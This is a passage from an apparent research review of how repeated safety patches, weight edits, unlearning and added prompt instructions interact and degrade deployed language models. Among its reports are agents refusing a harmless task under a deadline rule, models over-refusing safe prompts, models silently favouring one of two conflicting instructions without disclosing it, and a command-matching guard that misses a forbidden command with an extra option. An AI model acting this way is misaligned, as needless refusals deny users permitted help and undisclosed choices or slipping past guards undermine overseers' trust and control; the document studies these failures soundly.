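Training a patch requires a safer model for the patched model to imitate. The first stage adjusts the prefix until the patched model answers a set of prompts much as the safer model does. The second stage compares the safer model's answer to a prompt with the unpatched model's, and trains the patched model to favor the safer model's answer. For toxic language, Arif and colleagues kept only pairs in which the safer answer scored at most 0.5 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1 and the two scores differed by more than 0.3. With the first stage alone, the text stayed fluent but was almost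 as toxic as before. The second stage alone reduced toxicity but made the text less fluent. The whole process used 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours of GPU time.

They tested the patch on 120 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. The *toxic rate* is the share of prompts for which at least one of several sampled continuations is toxic. With five samples per prompt, the patch cut Llama-2-7B's toxic rate from 92.5% to 18.3%. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell only slightly, from 45.7% to 45.1%. Results on Llama-3-8B were similar. On a third model, Aya-23-8B, the toxic rate fell from 88.3% to 1.7%, but the MMLU score dropped from 49.4% to 44.0%.

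An unchanged exam score is weak evidence that a patch did no other harm. Arif and colleagues also trained a patch against gender bias, and they print two outputs from the patched model. One prompt begins with a friend who likes the colour gray and the other with a friend who likes collecting. The model continued both with nearly the same description of a sociable person who enjoys travelling. The continuations contain no gendered pronouns, so they score well on bias, but they don't follow from the prompts.

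Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) designed *PatchBench* to test whether a safety patch damages a model's responses to requests similar to the one it is meant to fix. They collected 400 cases in which a model had given usable help with a harmful request. For each case, they generated 19 variants of the harmful request and 10 harmless requests with similar wording or structure. They then tried four methods that patch a model by altering its internal activity as it runs. Some patched models refused many of the harmless requests even though their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had hardly changed. The furniture shop's chemical filter had the same fault, and a general exam would have missed it because it would not have included a question about cleaning leather.

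### Adding a second and third patch

Arif and colleagues tried three ways of combining patches on Llama-2-7B. In sequential training, they trained one prefix against toxicity and then trained the same prefix further against bias. In stacking, they froze the first prefix and trained a second one to use alongside it. In merging, they trained the patches separately and averaged their parameters. In an appendix, they extended all three methods to a third problem, compliance with harmful requests.

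These tests used 25 samples per prompt. The unpatched model had a toxic rate of 100%, and the toxicity patch alone reduced it to 43%.

| Method | Toxic rate after two patches | Toxic rate after three patches | Safe replies to harmful requests after three patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Sequential | 58% | 85% | 94% |
| Stacked | 83% | 93% | 100% |
| Merged | 100% | 99% | 8% |

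Arif and colleagues define forgetting as a measure's value after all later patches minus its value immediately after the patch that targeted it. For the toxic rate, forgetting was 85 − 43 = 42 percentage points with sequential training and 93 − 43 = 50 points with stacking. The toxicity patch had cut the rate by 57 points, so the two later patches undid 74% of its benefit with sequential training and 88% with stacking. Merging undid nearly all of the benefit and left safe replies at 8%, below the unpatched model's 10%, but with 77 test requests that is a difference of one or two replies.

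The stacking result is the most troubling for configuration control because the first prefix lost most of its effect while still in place and unaltered. A record showing that the toxicity patch was installed would have been accurate, but it would have misled anyone who took it to mean the patch still worked. Arif and colleagues nevertheless conclude that simply joining patches together produces a patch for several risks, which is hard to reconcile with a toxic rate of 93%.

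The figures from Arif and colleagues don't show clearly whether each added patch does more damage than the last. With sequential training, the second patch added 15 points to the toxic rate and the third added 27. With stacking, the second added 40 and the third added 10, though by then the rate could rise by only 17. They report only one order of patches, so the bias patch may do less damage than the refusal patch wherever it comes in the sequence.

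The forgetting measure does not work for bias because the published numbers are ambiguous. The two bias measures, one for gendered words in the text and one for the model's underlying preference between pronouns, have identical values in every sequential and stacked result, probably because both columns contain a combined score. After three sequential patches the value is 0.18. The bias patch alone scored 0.01 for gendered words and 0.49 for pronoun preference, an average of 0.25. If 0.18 is a combined score, it is below that average and shows no forgetting, but if it is the score for gendered words, it is well above 0.01 and shows a good deal of forgetting.

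Arif and colleagues also tested *replay*, which mixes old training examples into the new training. They say it limited the loss of the toxicity fix, but after two sequential patches the toxic rate was 58% with or without it. Replay kept the text more fluent. They do not specify whether they used replay in the sequential run with three patches.

### Why the same kind of patch scores both 18.3% and 43%

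The single-patch test took five samples per prompt and the combination tests took 25. A prompt counts as toxic if any of its samples is toxic, so taking more samples produces a higher rate for the same model. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a toxic sample, a rate of 18.3% with five samples would become 1 − (1 − 0.183)^5, or about 64%, with 25. Prompts differ in this likelihood, which makes the increase smaller, so a rate of 43% with 25 samples is plausible.

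However, Arif and colleagues report elsewhere that the patched Llama-2-7B had a toxic rate of 12.5% with 25 samples. Taking more samples can't explain a lower rate, so something else must have differed between the tests, but they don't explain what. Sequential forgetting would be 72.5 points instead of 42 if measured from 12.5%. The 43% figure is the safer baseline because it comes from the same test as the two-patch results and appears beside them.

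### Thousands of edits to the weights

Researchers who edit facts in models have tested thousands of patches in a row, compared with two or three in safety research. ROME, an early editing method, treats a matrix inside the model as a lookup table and calculates a small change that gives one entry a new value. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. Each edit slightly disturbs other entries, and the next edit starts from the disturbed matrix.

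The original ROME failed within 100 edits. *Rebuilding ROME*, as summarised in *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), traced this collapse to the formula's inconsistent use of two versions of the vector that identifies an entry. Correcting the formula prevented the collapse through 5,000 edits, but the accumulated edits still slowly reduced the model's performance on other language tasks.

More recent tests give very different limits.

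| Editor | Model | Edits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-J-6B | 25 | Earlier edits lost and unrelated facts damaged, both scoring zero |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 1,000 | MMLU no better than guessing |
| AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | MMLU no better than guessing |
| MEMIT | LLaMA2-13B | 4,000 | Zero on the editing measures |
| AlphaEdit | LLaMA-3 | 7,000 | Average score of 0.01 out of 1 |
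| MEMOIR | LLaMA-3 | 15,000 | Average score of 0.88 |
| HiEdit | Llama-3-8B | 20,000 | Sampled early and recent edits still work |
| StableEdit | GPT-J-6B and two others | 500,000 | Ahead of the rival UltraEdit on every measure |

The number of edits a model can take depends on the model as well as the editor. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), the source of the ROME result, found that MEMIT left GPT-J-6B undamaged in the same test. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) is the source of the zero for MEMIT after 4,000 edits. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) found that 1,000 MEMIT edits reduced Mistral-7B to guessing but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by only about two points. Anand saw no principle that explained which combinations survived.

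Newer editors limit how far each edit can disturb the rest of the model. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, found that older methods overfit each new fact and made the edited matrices grow out of proportion. Their editor, ENCORE, stops each edit early and restrains this growth, and it reached 10,000 edits with no loss on other tasks. AlphaEdit confines each change to directions that leave a chosen body of knowledge untouched. According to *HoReN* (2026), UltraEdit keeps running statistics of the model's internal activity so that later edits stay in proportion to earlier ones. StableEdit, introduced in *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), builds on similar normalisation and has been tested with up to 2 million edits.

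Most of these records come from the inventors of the winning method. AlphaEdit was designed for long sequences of edits, but other researchers now report that it collapses. In *MEMOIR* (2025), a method called GRACE kept all 7,000 edits but applied only 31% of them when the question was reworded, so most of its patches were narrow. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that competing editors lost their earliest edits first, which a developer would miss by retesting only the latest fix.

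Damage can also come early and then level off. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied ROME to models that do not generate text strictly from left to right. After 100 edits, about 99% of the new facts remained in place. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 100% to about 67% within the first ten edits, then recovered to roughly 73%.

### Damage that ordinary tests miss

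In Anand's three collapsed models, the edits still scored a perfect 1.00. A model that did no better than guessing would have passed an evaluation that checked only whether each fix worked.

Anand also found harm when the exam score did not change. Anand inserted 1,000 new facts into Qwen2.5-7B, then asked it about 174 other facts and supplied documents that agreed or disagreed with what the model had learned. With a cautious LoRA method, the model scored 62.75% on MMLU before and after, but became much worse at judging which documents to believe. Its error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2% on the quarter of decisions where it was most confident. In a test with a real search step and deliberately conflicting documents, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. Random changes of the same size to the same layers did almost no harm. A fluency test would have given some warning, since the model's perplexity,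 a measure of how badly it predicts text, had tripled.

Anand then tested MEMIT's changes to five layers separately and in combination. Changing any one layer alone had almost no effect on how the model judged documents. Changing all five reduced the spread of its preferences between memory and document by 38%, and removing any one layer's changes reversed about half of that reduction. The changes are parts of one editing process, not five separate patches, but they show that individually harmless changes can do harm in combination.

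The order of the edits also affected the harm. When Anand applied the same 1,000 edits to Mistral-7B in three different orders, the measured harm varied more than threefold, so nobody could have forecast it accurately from the list of edits alone.

### Removing information one request at a time

*Unlearning* means making a trained model forget particular material, such as private data or instructions for a weapon. Unlearning requests arrive over the life of a product, so they resemble incident-driven patches more closely than a batch of invented facts does. *FIT to Forget* (2026) reports that one removal does little harm to Llama-3-8B, but 25 removals in a row cause rapid decline.

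That comparison doesn't show whether the removals interact, because 25 small independent losses could also add up to a large one. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) provides the missing control by comparing removals made separately, each on a fresh copy of the model, with the same removals made in sequence. The targeted text was forgotten equally thoroughly in both cases. The model lost more general ability per removal in the sequence, and the gap widened as removals accumulated. Of the evidence here, this result best fits a rising q.

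If each removal request reduced a model's remaining ability by 3%, the losses would compound, leaving 54% of its original ability after 20 requests. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning research, notes that the loss per step is often much greater than 3%.

One remedy is to restrict each new removal to changes that barely affect the earlier ones. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) reports that this preserves more of the model's ability without weakening the removals. In its tests, two earlier remedies, including the method proposed in *Adaptive Localization*, failed to maintain both ability and the removals as requests accumulated. A survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), warns that stable average performance doesn't show that old removals still hold, since later training can bring the removed material back. It recommends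 retesting old targets after every later request.

### Preserving safety through later training

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when nobody intends it to. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on harmless maths problems. Afterwards it complied with 66.0% of harmful requests.

The most reliable of the six remedies compared was a form of replay that stores old safety prompts with the model's original output scores and penalises the model for drifting from those scores. It cut harmful compliance to 0.5%, while the maths score fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. A method that only discouraged changes to weights important for safety left harmful compliance at 44.8%.

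The fixes had drawbacks that the maths score did not measure. When a tenth of the new training data was harmful, the replay method held compliance to 2.3%, but the model refused 14.4% of safe prompts, compared with 1.3% under ordinary fine-tuning. A method that stored no old examples but tied the model's internal activity to that of the original refused only 3.0% of safe prompts. However, it failed when the harmful share reached a fifth, with compliance rising to 55.6%. Reducing the number of stored examples in the replay method from 250 to 50 raised compliance only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

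Alssum and colleagues tested one later round of training. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) tested three, covering programming, summaries of German text and science questions in all six possible orders. These rounds were planned improvements rather than responses to incidents, yet every sequence without replay left the model less safe. Harmful compliance rose on average from 52.1% to 68.7% on Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% on Llama-3-8B. Some of the harm attributed to reactive patching may therefore come from repeated training of any kind.

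On average across the six orders, the damage slowed over successive rounds. Llama's compliance rose from 5.8% to 23.2% after the first round, 29.7% after the second and 33.5% after the third. Mistral's peaked after the second round and then fell slightly.

However, the effect of a given round was hard to predict. Training Llama on science questions raised compliance by 4.6 points when that round came first, and by 12.9 or 21.7 points when it came last, depending on the order of the other two. The programming round raised compliance by 24.6 points when it came first but lowered it by 2.5 or 14.2 points when it came last. A developer who tested the programming data on the original model would have wrongly expected it to raise compliance in the last round too. These results are better evidence that changes become hard to predict than that harm grows with every change.

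Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then tested two kinds of replay separately, each using 500 stored examples. One trains the model on correct responses, mostly refusals, and the other trains it to match the original model's output scores. The table gives averages over three of the six orders.

| After three rounds of training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
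|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Correct responses | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Original scores | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

Matching the original scores preserves the baseline, including its faults. This works well for Llama, which was fairly safe to begin with, but poorly for Mistral, which already answered half of the harmful requests. Training on correct responses fixes Mistral's fault but makes the model far too cautious. Its refusal rate on a harder set of harmless requests rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. Scores on the three new tasks were similar across methods, so they would not have revealed the problem.

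Changing the stored examples helped somewhat. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado combined both kinds of replay and raised the share of harmless examples from 30% to 50%. Mistral's refusal rate on the harder harmless requests fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, but the rate at which it answered harmful requests rose by 1 to 6 points. They tried this in only two orders.

### Retraining from the baseline

None of these experiments reproduces what a large AI company does. Most use open models with 1 to 13 billion weights, some of them several years old, and a larger model may have more room for separate fixes. The safety experiments apply only two or three patches. Those that apply thousands mostly make factual edits, which are easier to check than a change in how a model handles a distressed user. Companies may also bundle several training changes into one release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025,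 while these researchers mostly add changes one at a time.

The biggest omission from these experiments is full retraining between patches. A company can return to an earlier model and train it on the examples behind every fix at once, so that a later fix can't overwrite an earlier one. *SoK* describes the equivalent for unlearning, which is repeating all the accumulated removals whenever a new request arrives. This takes more computation as the list grows, and joint training can still produce conflicts, but the order of past incidents no longer matters.

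A fairer test of accumulation would apply 20 real safety fixes to a large model one at a time, in several random orders, and compare the resulting models with one trained on all 20 at once. If the sequentially patched models were worse, the difference would measure the harm from patching one incident at a time. If all the models were equally bad, the fixes would be in conflict, and better record-keeping would not resolve the conflict.

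## Experiments that add instructions, filters and repeated repairs

Many incident-driven patches don't change the weights. A developer adds a sentence to the system prompt or a filter to the harness, and can delete it the next day. Later training can't overwrite such a patch, but the patch can still stop working. The toxicity prefix that Arif and colleagues froze lost most of its effect when combined with other prefixes, and a written instruction can fail in the same way.

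### How many instructions a model can follow

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on IFScale, a benchmark in which a model writes a business report that must include a list of exact words. Each word counted as one instruction. The lists grew from 10 words to 500 in steps of 10, with five runs at each length, and a program checked which words appeared. At 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed nearly perfect up to about 150 words, then declined. GPT-4.1 declined steadily as the lists grew, and the weakest models dropped early and then levelled off at 7 to 15%.

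Those limits are out of date. Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI systems, reran the experiment in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000. GPT-5.5 held 99% accuracy up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.

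Including a required word is easier than following most real instructions. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models a mixture of rules for a short essay. Five rules stayed the same throughout, including a word-count range, a required closing sentence and an exact number of paragraphs. The others required or forbade particular words. A program counted an answer as perfect only if it satisfied every rule. The last column shows what would happen if Sonnet 5 followed each rule as reliably in a long list as it did in a list of ten.

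| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 at constant reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 59.4% | 88% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 11.9% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | 1.9% | 0% | 60% |

Part of the gap between Arize's results and Eliav's comes from the scoring. GPT-5.5 scored 99% on 5,000 words, which means it missed about 50, so it would score zero if only perfect answers counted. If a model follows each of N rules independently with probability p, it follows all of them with probability p^N. Sonnet 5's 93.8% on ten rules implies a p of about 99.4%, which would give 60% perfect answers at 80 rules. The actual result was zero, so individual rules must have become harder to follow as the list grew. This could be a limit of the model, or the required words may have competed for space in a short essay.

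In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), Vasileva tested whether particular rules interfere with each other. In more than 82,000 samples from 14 models, with up to 12 constraints at once, missing one constraint barely predicted missing another (the average correlation between failures was 0.017). Vasileva concludes that pairs of constraints rarely interfere, and that compliance collapses because small failure rates compound. A model that follows each constraint 90% of the time would satisfy six at once only 53% of the time. The full text also reports that each constraint fails somewhat more often as others are added.

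These experiments show a form of accumulation, since the damage depends on the number of instructions and no single one causes it. But the models received each list all at once, so the experiments cannot show whether adding instructions piece by piece makes things worse.

### Omission and order

Models given too many instructions fail mostly by omitting some of them. In IFScale, when asked to include 500 specific words, Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 for every one it included in an altered form. Omissions are a problem for configuration control because the answer may look normal and the record correctly shows the instruction in place.

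Position affects which instructions a model drops. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of each instruction list by the rate in the first third. The ratio was near 1 for short lists and peaked at around 150 to 200 instructions, where models followed the early ones more reliably. It fell for longer lists as errors spread throughout the list. A developer who appends each patch to the end of a long prompt may therefore be putting the newest fix where the model is most likely to drop it.

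However, the direction of the effect varies by model. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment in which GPT-4 and two other models favoured early items in a list while two Llama models favoured late ones. When Eliav moved 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message, compliance rose by 6.6 percentage points on Claude Haiku and fell by 8.7 on Gemini Flash. A developer who swaps the underlying model may therefore change which patches work without editing any of them.

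Scattering instructions through a conversation also makes them easier to miss. In MMMT-IF, another test in Kutomanov's review, users added up to six formatting requirements over 20 turns. Average compliance fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the last. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised compliance by 22.3 points on average, so finding the instructions was much of the difficulty.

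### Contradiction

In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) of IBM's research division studied conflict in sets of up to ten instructions. After they removed outright contradictions, Llama-3.3-70B followed 88% of instructions in sets of two but only 66% in sets of ten. They attribute part of the decline to "soft conflicts", pairs of instructions that are hard but possible to follow together. To measure how much a pair conflicted, they gave the model only those two instructions and counted the answers that failed to follow at least one.

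The average conflict score rose from 0.24 for sets of two instructions to 2.03 for sets of ten, although the typical pair was no more in conflict in the longer sets. The formula adds up the scores of all ordered pairs and divides by the number of instructions, k, so the result grows in proportion to k − 1 even if the conflict within each pair stays the same. Dividing the score by k − 1 removes this effect and gives 0.24 for sets of two and 0.23 for sets of ten. The score also counts a pair as conflicting when the model merely fails one difficult instruction.

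When two instructions contradict each other, models tend not to mention it. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing personas with no rule for which should take priority. The models often recognised the conflict when asked directly, but they rarely disclosed it while doing the task and frequently favoured one side. A developer reading the output would often see a confident reply with no warning that the model had ignored one of the instructions.

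Putting a patch in the system prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on 41 conflicts between a system instruction and a user's request, such as different output formats. It also tested the same pairs of instructions together in one message. Compared with that arrangement, placing the system instruction in the system prompt raised compliance with it by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B, but lowered it by 29 points in one of the Llama models.

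Any of these contradictions can arise from just two instructions. The experiments therefore show that one careless addition can do damage, and a longer list matters only because it gives a new instruction more chances to contradict an old one.

### Over-application

A patch can also affect cases its author did not consider. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) describes two rules for models that write code. One required the model to preserve a number's type, and the other required it to reject invalid input. With the first rule alone, code from both models tested handled a decimal correctly and returned 29.75, but with both rules in force, the model treated the decimal as a type violation and rejected it. Neither rule was wrong, but every genuine deviation from a written rule in this experiment involved a rule that did not state which inputs it covered.

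*The Memory Trap* (2026) formalizes the problem for agents that save notes about past work. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the agent's experience H supports a lesson, and sc(m) the situations covered by the saved note m. The note is too broad if sc(m) contains anything outside sc(H). Suppose an agent learns that it can safely act without checking in one setting, c₀. A note that records the setting, (act, c₀), is sound, but a note that records only "act" covers every setting. An agent can also apply a properly limited note outside its stated scope, so better wording removes only one source of error.

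Clear exceptions help but don't prevent every error. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), models kept applying a default rule in 3.5% of relevant responses even though a documented professional exception applied, and wrongly invoked an exception in 1.3%. These rates are low, but a shop with 10,000 such conversations a month would, at the 3.5% rate, refuse 350 customers something its policy allowed.

### Three sound instructions and a case nobody tested

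Suppose the furniture shop adds three instructions over a summer, each after a complaint:

1. The chatbot reveals a stranger's delivery address, so the shop tells it to look up an order only if the customer has given the order number.
2. Customers complain about repeating themselves, so the shop tells it never to ask for the same information twice.
3. A customer whose chair has collapsed receives assembly tips, so the shop tells it to check the order for a recall before replying about any product that may be dangerous.

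Each instruction passes a test on the complaint that prompted it. Then a parent writes that a bunk bed is wobbling and asks whether a child can sleep in it tonight. The chatbot asks for the order number, and the parent replies that it is lost. No reply can now satisfy all three instructions, because the third requires the chatbot to look up the order, the first forbids looking it up without the number, and the second forbids asking for the number again.

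Any two of the three instructions would have worked together. Without the first, the chatbot could find the order by name; without the second, it could ask the parent to search again; without the third, it could pass the conversation to a member of staff. A check of every pair would therefore find nothing wrong. In an ablation, the engineer would blame whichever instruction they removed first. A set of 30 instructions contains 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

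The better answer is to tell the parent not to use the bed and to look up recalls by product name, which needs no order number. The third instruction uses the word "order" because the customer with the broken chair had supplied an order number. This is accumulation in the strict sense, because the fault exists only when all three patches are present. The experiments on contradiction mostly pair two instructions, so they are not designed to find it.

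### What filters cost in refused requests

A filter trained to detect one kind of harm can start flagging others. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes a model trained to detect cyber attacks that began to flag chemical harms and misinformation too, although its prompt covered only cyber attacks. Further training on following instructions largely corrected this but slightly reduced performance on the original task. The extra training appears to have made the model apply the definition in its prompt again instead of a general sense of what counts as harmful.

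Arize ran into a filter by accident when Claude Opus 4.7 refused to write some of the business reports, apparently because the word lists contained combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". Longer lists drew more refusals even when Arize deliberately chose harmless words. Arize had to screen the whole vocabulary for alarming terms and still retry many requests. It inferred the cause without inside access to the system and published no refusal rate. If the explanation is right, instructions and filters interact, because every sentence added to a prompt gives a filter more text to wrongly flag.

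Written rules can also cause needless refusals. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, recorded 118 failures by AI agents working in one personal repository, along with the fixes. One rule required agents to stop and ask before doing non-essential work on tools when a deadline was near. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi later replayed an old task, a harmless request to estimate how long a job would take. The agents read the current date from the computer's clock, so the deadlines in the old files looked imminent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5 each declined all six times, and Gemini 3.8 Flash declined three times out of six. The older Sonnet 4.5 did the task. The rule had never caused this refusal in its original setting, but a change in the date was enough to produce it.

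The same repository also had a check that worked with almost no overhead. Agents kept adding new skill files, written instructions for particular tasks, without updating the number of skills stated elsewhere. Without the check, Sonnet 5.5 made this mistake in all three replays. With it, the software blocked the change and reported the true count, and the agent corrected the documents in both runs it completed. The agent declined the third run because of the deadline rule. Five completed runs are too few for a firm conclusion, but it is clear enough why the check worked. It compared the stated number with one it could calculate, and its error message showed the agent how to finish the task.

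Another guard in the repository matched the text of commands. It blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions and all four attempts to overwrite shared history by force. It also blocked a harmless documentation edit because it quoted a forbidden command, and missed a real forbidden command with an extra option in the middle. Like the furniture shop's chemical filter, it looked for a sign of danger but could not test whether danger was present.

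### Adding patches one at a time

In *Trace2Skill*, the experiment closest to real patching, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a spreadsheet skill file written by Anthropic and had an AI agent attempt 200 tasks. The model running the agent then studied the failures and proposed patches to the file. In one arm it edited the file after every attempt, in another after every four attempts, and in a third it collected all the patches and merged them at once. The table shows the share of 200 new tasks that each version solved, averaged over three runs.

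| Version of the skill file | Larger model (122B) | Smaller model (35B) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.3% | 9.7% |
| Edited after every attempt | 61.8% | 26.0% |
| Edited after every four attempts | 59.0% | 26.2% |
| All patches merged at once | 65.8% | 27.0% |

Sequential patching greatly improved both models. Merging everything at once did even better, but its lead over the best sequential version on the larger model was four points, or eight tasks in 200. On two other measures, sequential editing did slightly better for the smaller model. The result mostly supports the view that patching works, though somewhat less well when done piecemeal. The experiment also provides a version of the comparison between successive patches and one combined repair that the fine-tuning experiments lacked.

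Ni and colleagues also tried adding the best available patch at each step, judged on 32 validation tasks. With patches drawn from failed attempts, or from failed and successful ones together, performance rose for a few steps and then levelled off. With patches drawn only from successful attempts, it dipped and only partly recovered. All three stayed below the fully merged version. The overall score stalled because new patches fixed some tasks but broke others that had worked before. Later patches also tended to repeat advice already in the file. Further repairs seem to have stopped helping at this point, but noise could also explain the result. An agent's results vary between runs, so chance accounts for some of the broken tasks. And with only 32 validation tasks, the standard error on a success rate near 50% is about nine points, so the patch that scored best at each step may often have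 done so by luck.

Other evidence that accumulation does harm is weaker. SEQUOR, a test reviewed by Kutomanov, measured compliance with constraints over 50-turn conversations. Compliance fell by more than 11% with one constraint, by more than 38% with several from the start, and by more than 40% when users introduced several one after another. The number of constraints mattered far more than whether they arrived gradually. In a separate experiment across 1,650 coding sessions, cited by Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, neither the length, the order nor the internal conflicts of an instruction file had a statistically significant effect on compliance.

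Some systems for automatic patching have also kept working well as they grew. *TellOnce* (2026) tested whether a program could file a user's correction against the right existing rule. The program decided correctly in 13 to 15 of 16 cases, whether the library contained 2 rules or 497. This shows that a large collection of rules can stay organised, but not that a model obeys them all. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) reports that successive prompt patches often improved scores, but it measured those gains on the tasks used to write the patches.

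These averages can hide failures in a real chain of patches. To stop agents from editing outdated files, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a timer that synchronised the repository in the background. The timer set aside and re-applied unsaved edits 197 times while agents were working, and some of these interruptions caused conflicts between files. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then added another patch to pause the timer. The first patch did the damage on its own, so even this chain shows one bad change followed by a repair.

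### Repeated repair of infrastructure code

AI models increasingly write the patches themselves, as in Trace2Skill, so it matters how well they preserve what already works. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, August 2026) examines this in cloud infrastructure code, the text files that specify a company's servers, storage and access permissions. The study covers fixes written by AI models, not fixes made to an AI system.

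Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote code for 458 scenarios under several prompting methods and settings. A security scanner checked each version and returned its findings to the model, which could revise the code up to five times. This produced 5,968 timelines and 4,440 pairs of successive versions with scan results for both. Agyekum and Santos tracked 30 security checks and counted a regression whenever a check passed in one version and failed in the next.

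One check can apply to several parts of the same file, which complicates counting regressions. Suppose two storage folders are encrypted and a revision removes encryption from one. The inclusive count records a regression, but the strict count does not, because the check still passes for the other folder.

| Count | Timelines with a regression | Revisions with a regression |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 13.8% | 24.8% |
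| Strict | 3.3% | 5.2% |

Agyekum and Santos describe most of the difference as a measurement artifact and prefer the strict figure. That figure seems too low, since losing encryption on one folder, as in the storage example, is a real fault. The inclusive count is too high, because as defined it would record a regression even if one folder passed and the other failed, both before and after the revision. The true rate is probably between the two. The rate per revision is more informative than the rate per timeline, because at least 1,528 timelines had no pair of scanned versions and so could not show a regression.

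Revisions with a regression changed an average of 140 lines, compared with 54 for the others. In 79% of the revisions with a regression, the model had added, removed or reorganised whole blocks of code, often dropping security settings. A difficult file could lead to both large rewrites and regressions, so the link doesn't prove that one causes the other. Small edits to an AI system aren't necessarily safe either, as Anthropic's two-sentence limit on reply length shows.

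The study gives little evidence that each repair is riskier than the last. On the inclusive count, the share of revisions with a regression rose from 22.8% in the first round to 29.5% in the third, but fell to 20.8% by the fifth. The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% to 83.4% after four rounds, then fell to 82.6%. These averages cover different files in each round, because a file left the process once it passed every check. Later repairs reversed 36.6% of the regressions, usually at the next attempt, although some checks kept switching between pass and fail.

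Agyekum and Santos cite two earlier experiments on ordinary code with less encouraging results. In one, vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% after five rounds of AI revision. In the other, 43.7% of GPT-4o's revision chains contained more vulnerabilities than the code they started from. Agyekum and Santos ran each of their own configurations only once, and the models they tested date from late 2024, so newer models may well do better. They suggest telling the model which checks have newly failed, because existing repair loops list every fault without showing which ones the last fix introduced.

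## What version records show about changes to deployed systems

Researchers created most of the patches in these experiments specifically for research, whereas version records show what developers changed in products that people were using. The most detailed public records are of prompts, because text is easy to save and compare. Outsiders have much less to examine for weights, filters and routing rules.

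### How developers edit prompts

In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) examined 1,262 changed prompts from 243 open-source Python projects, using records up to August 2024. They sorted the edits by hand. Some prompts had changed in several ways at once, so they counted 1,463 edits in total.

Developers added material 440 times and removed it 129 times, about 3.4 additions for every removal. The ratio was slightly higher for the instructions and constraints that guide a model's behaviour, where 51% of edits were additions and 13% were removals. Prompts in these projects therefore tended to accumulate rules.

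Most of the rules were probably not incident-driven patches. About 60% of the commits (saved sets of changes) that changed a prompt added a feature, and only 19% fixed a bug. When developers fixed bugs, they most often changed an existing instruction, which suggests they weren't adding a new one after every complaint. These shares are rough, because a language model classified the commits using an approach that Tafreshipour and colleagues describe as 51% accurate.

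The reasons for changes were often missing. Of 931 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to their changes, only 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt. Of those, 142 were as vague as "Update prompts", which leaves 62 (6.7% of the total) with any specific information. The version history still preserved the old wording, so these developers could find out what had been running but often not why. That may be one reason they removed so little, since it is risky to delete a line if nobody remembers what it was for.

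These figures describe volunteer and small commercial projects from before the current generation of models. They are a baseline for newer records, the best of which is Anthropic's archive of prompts for its Claude apps. It contains the full text of successive prompts but no reasons for individual changes.

### Turnover in published and leaked prompts

Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, analysed 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. They took the prompts from four community collections, and most are leaked or reconstructed. Only 31 are official, all from Anthropic's archive and dated between July 2024 and May 2026.

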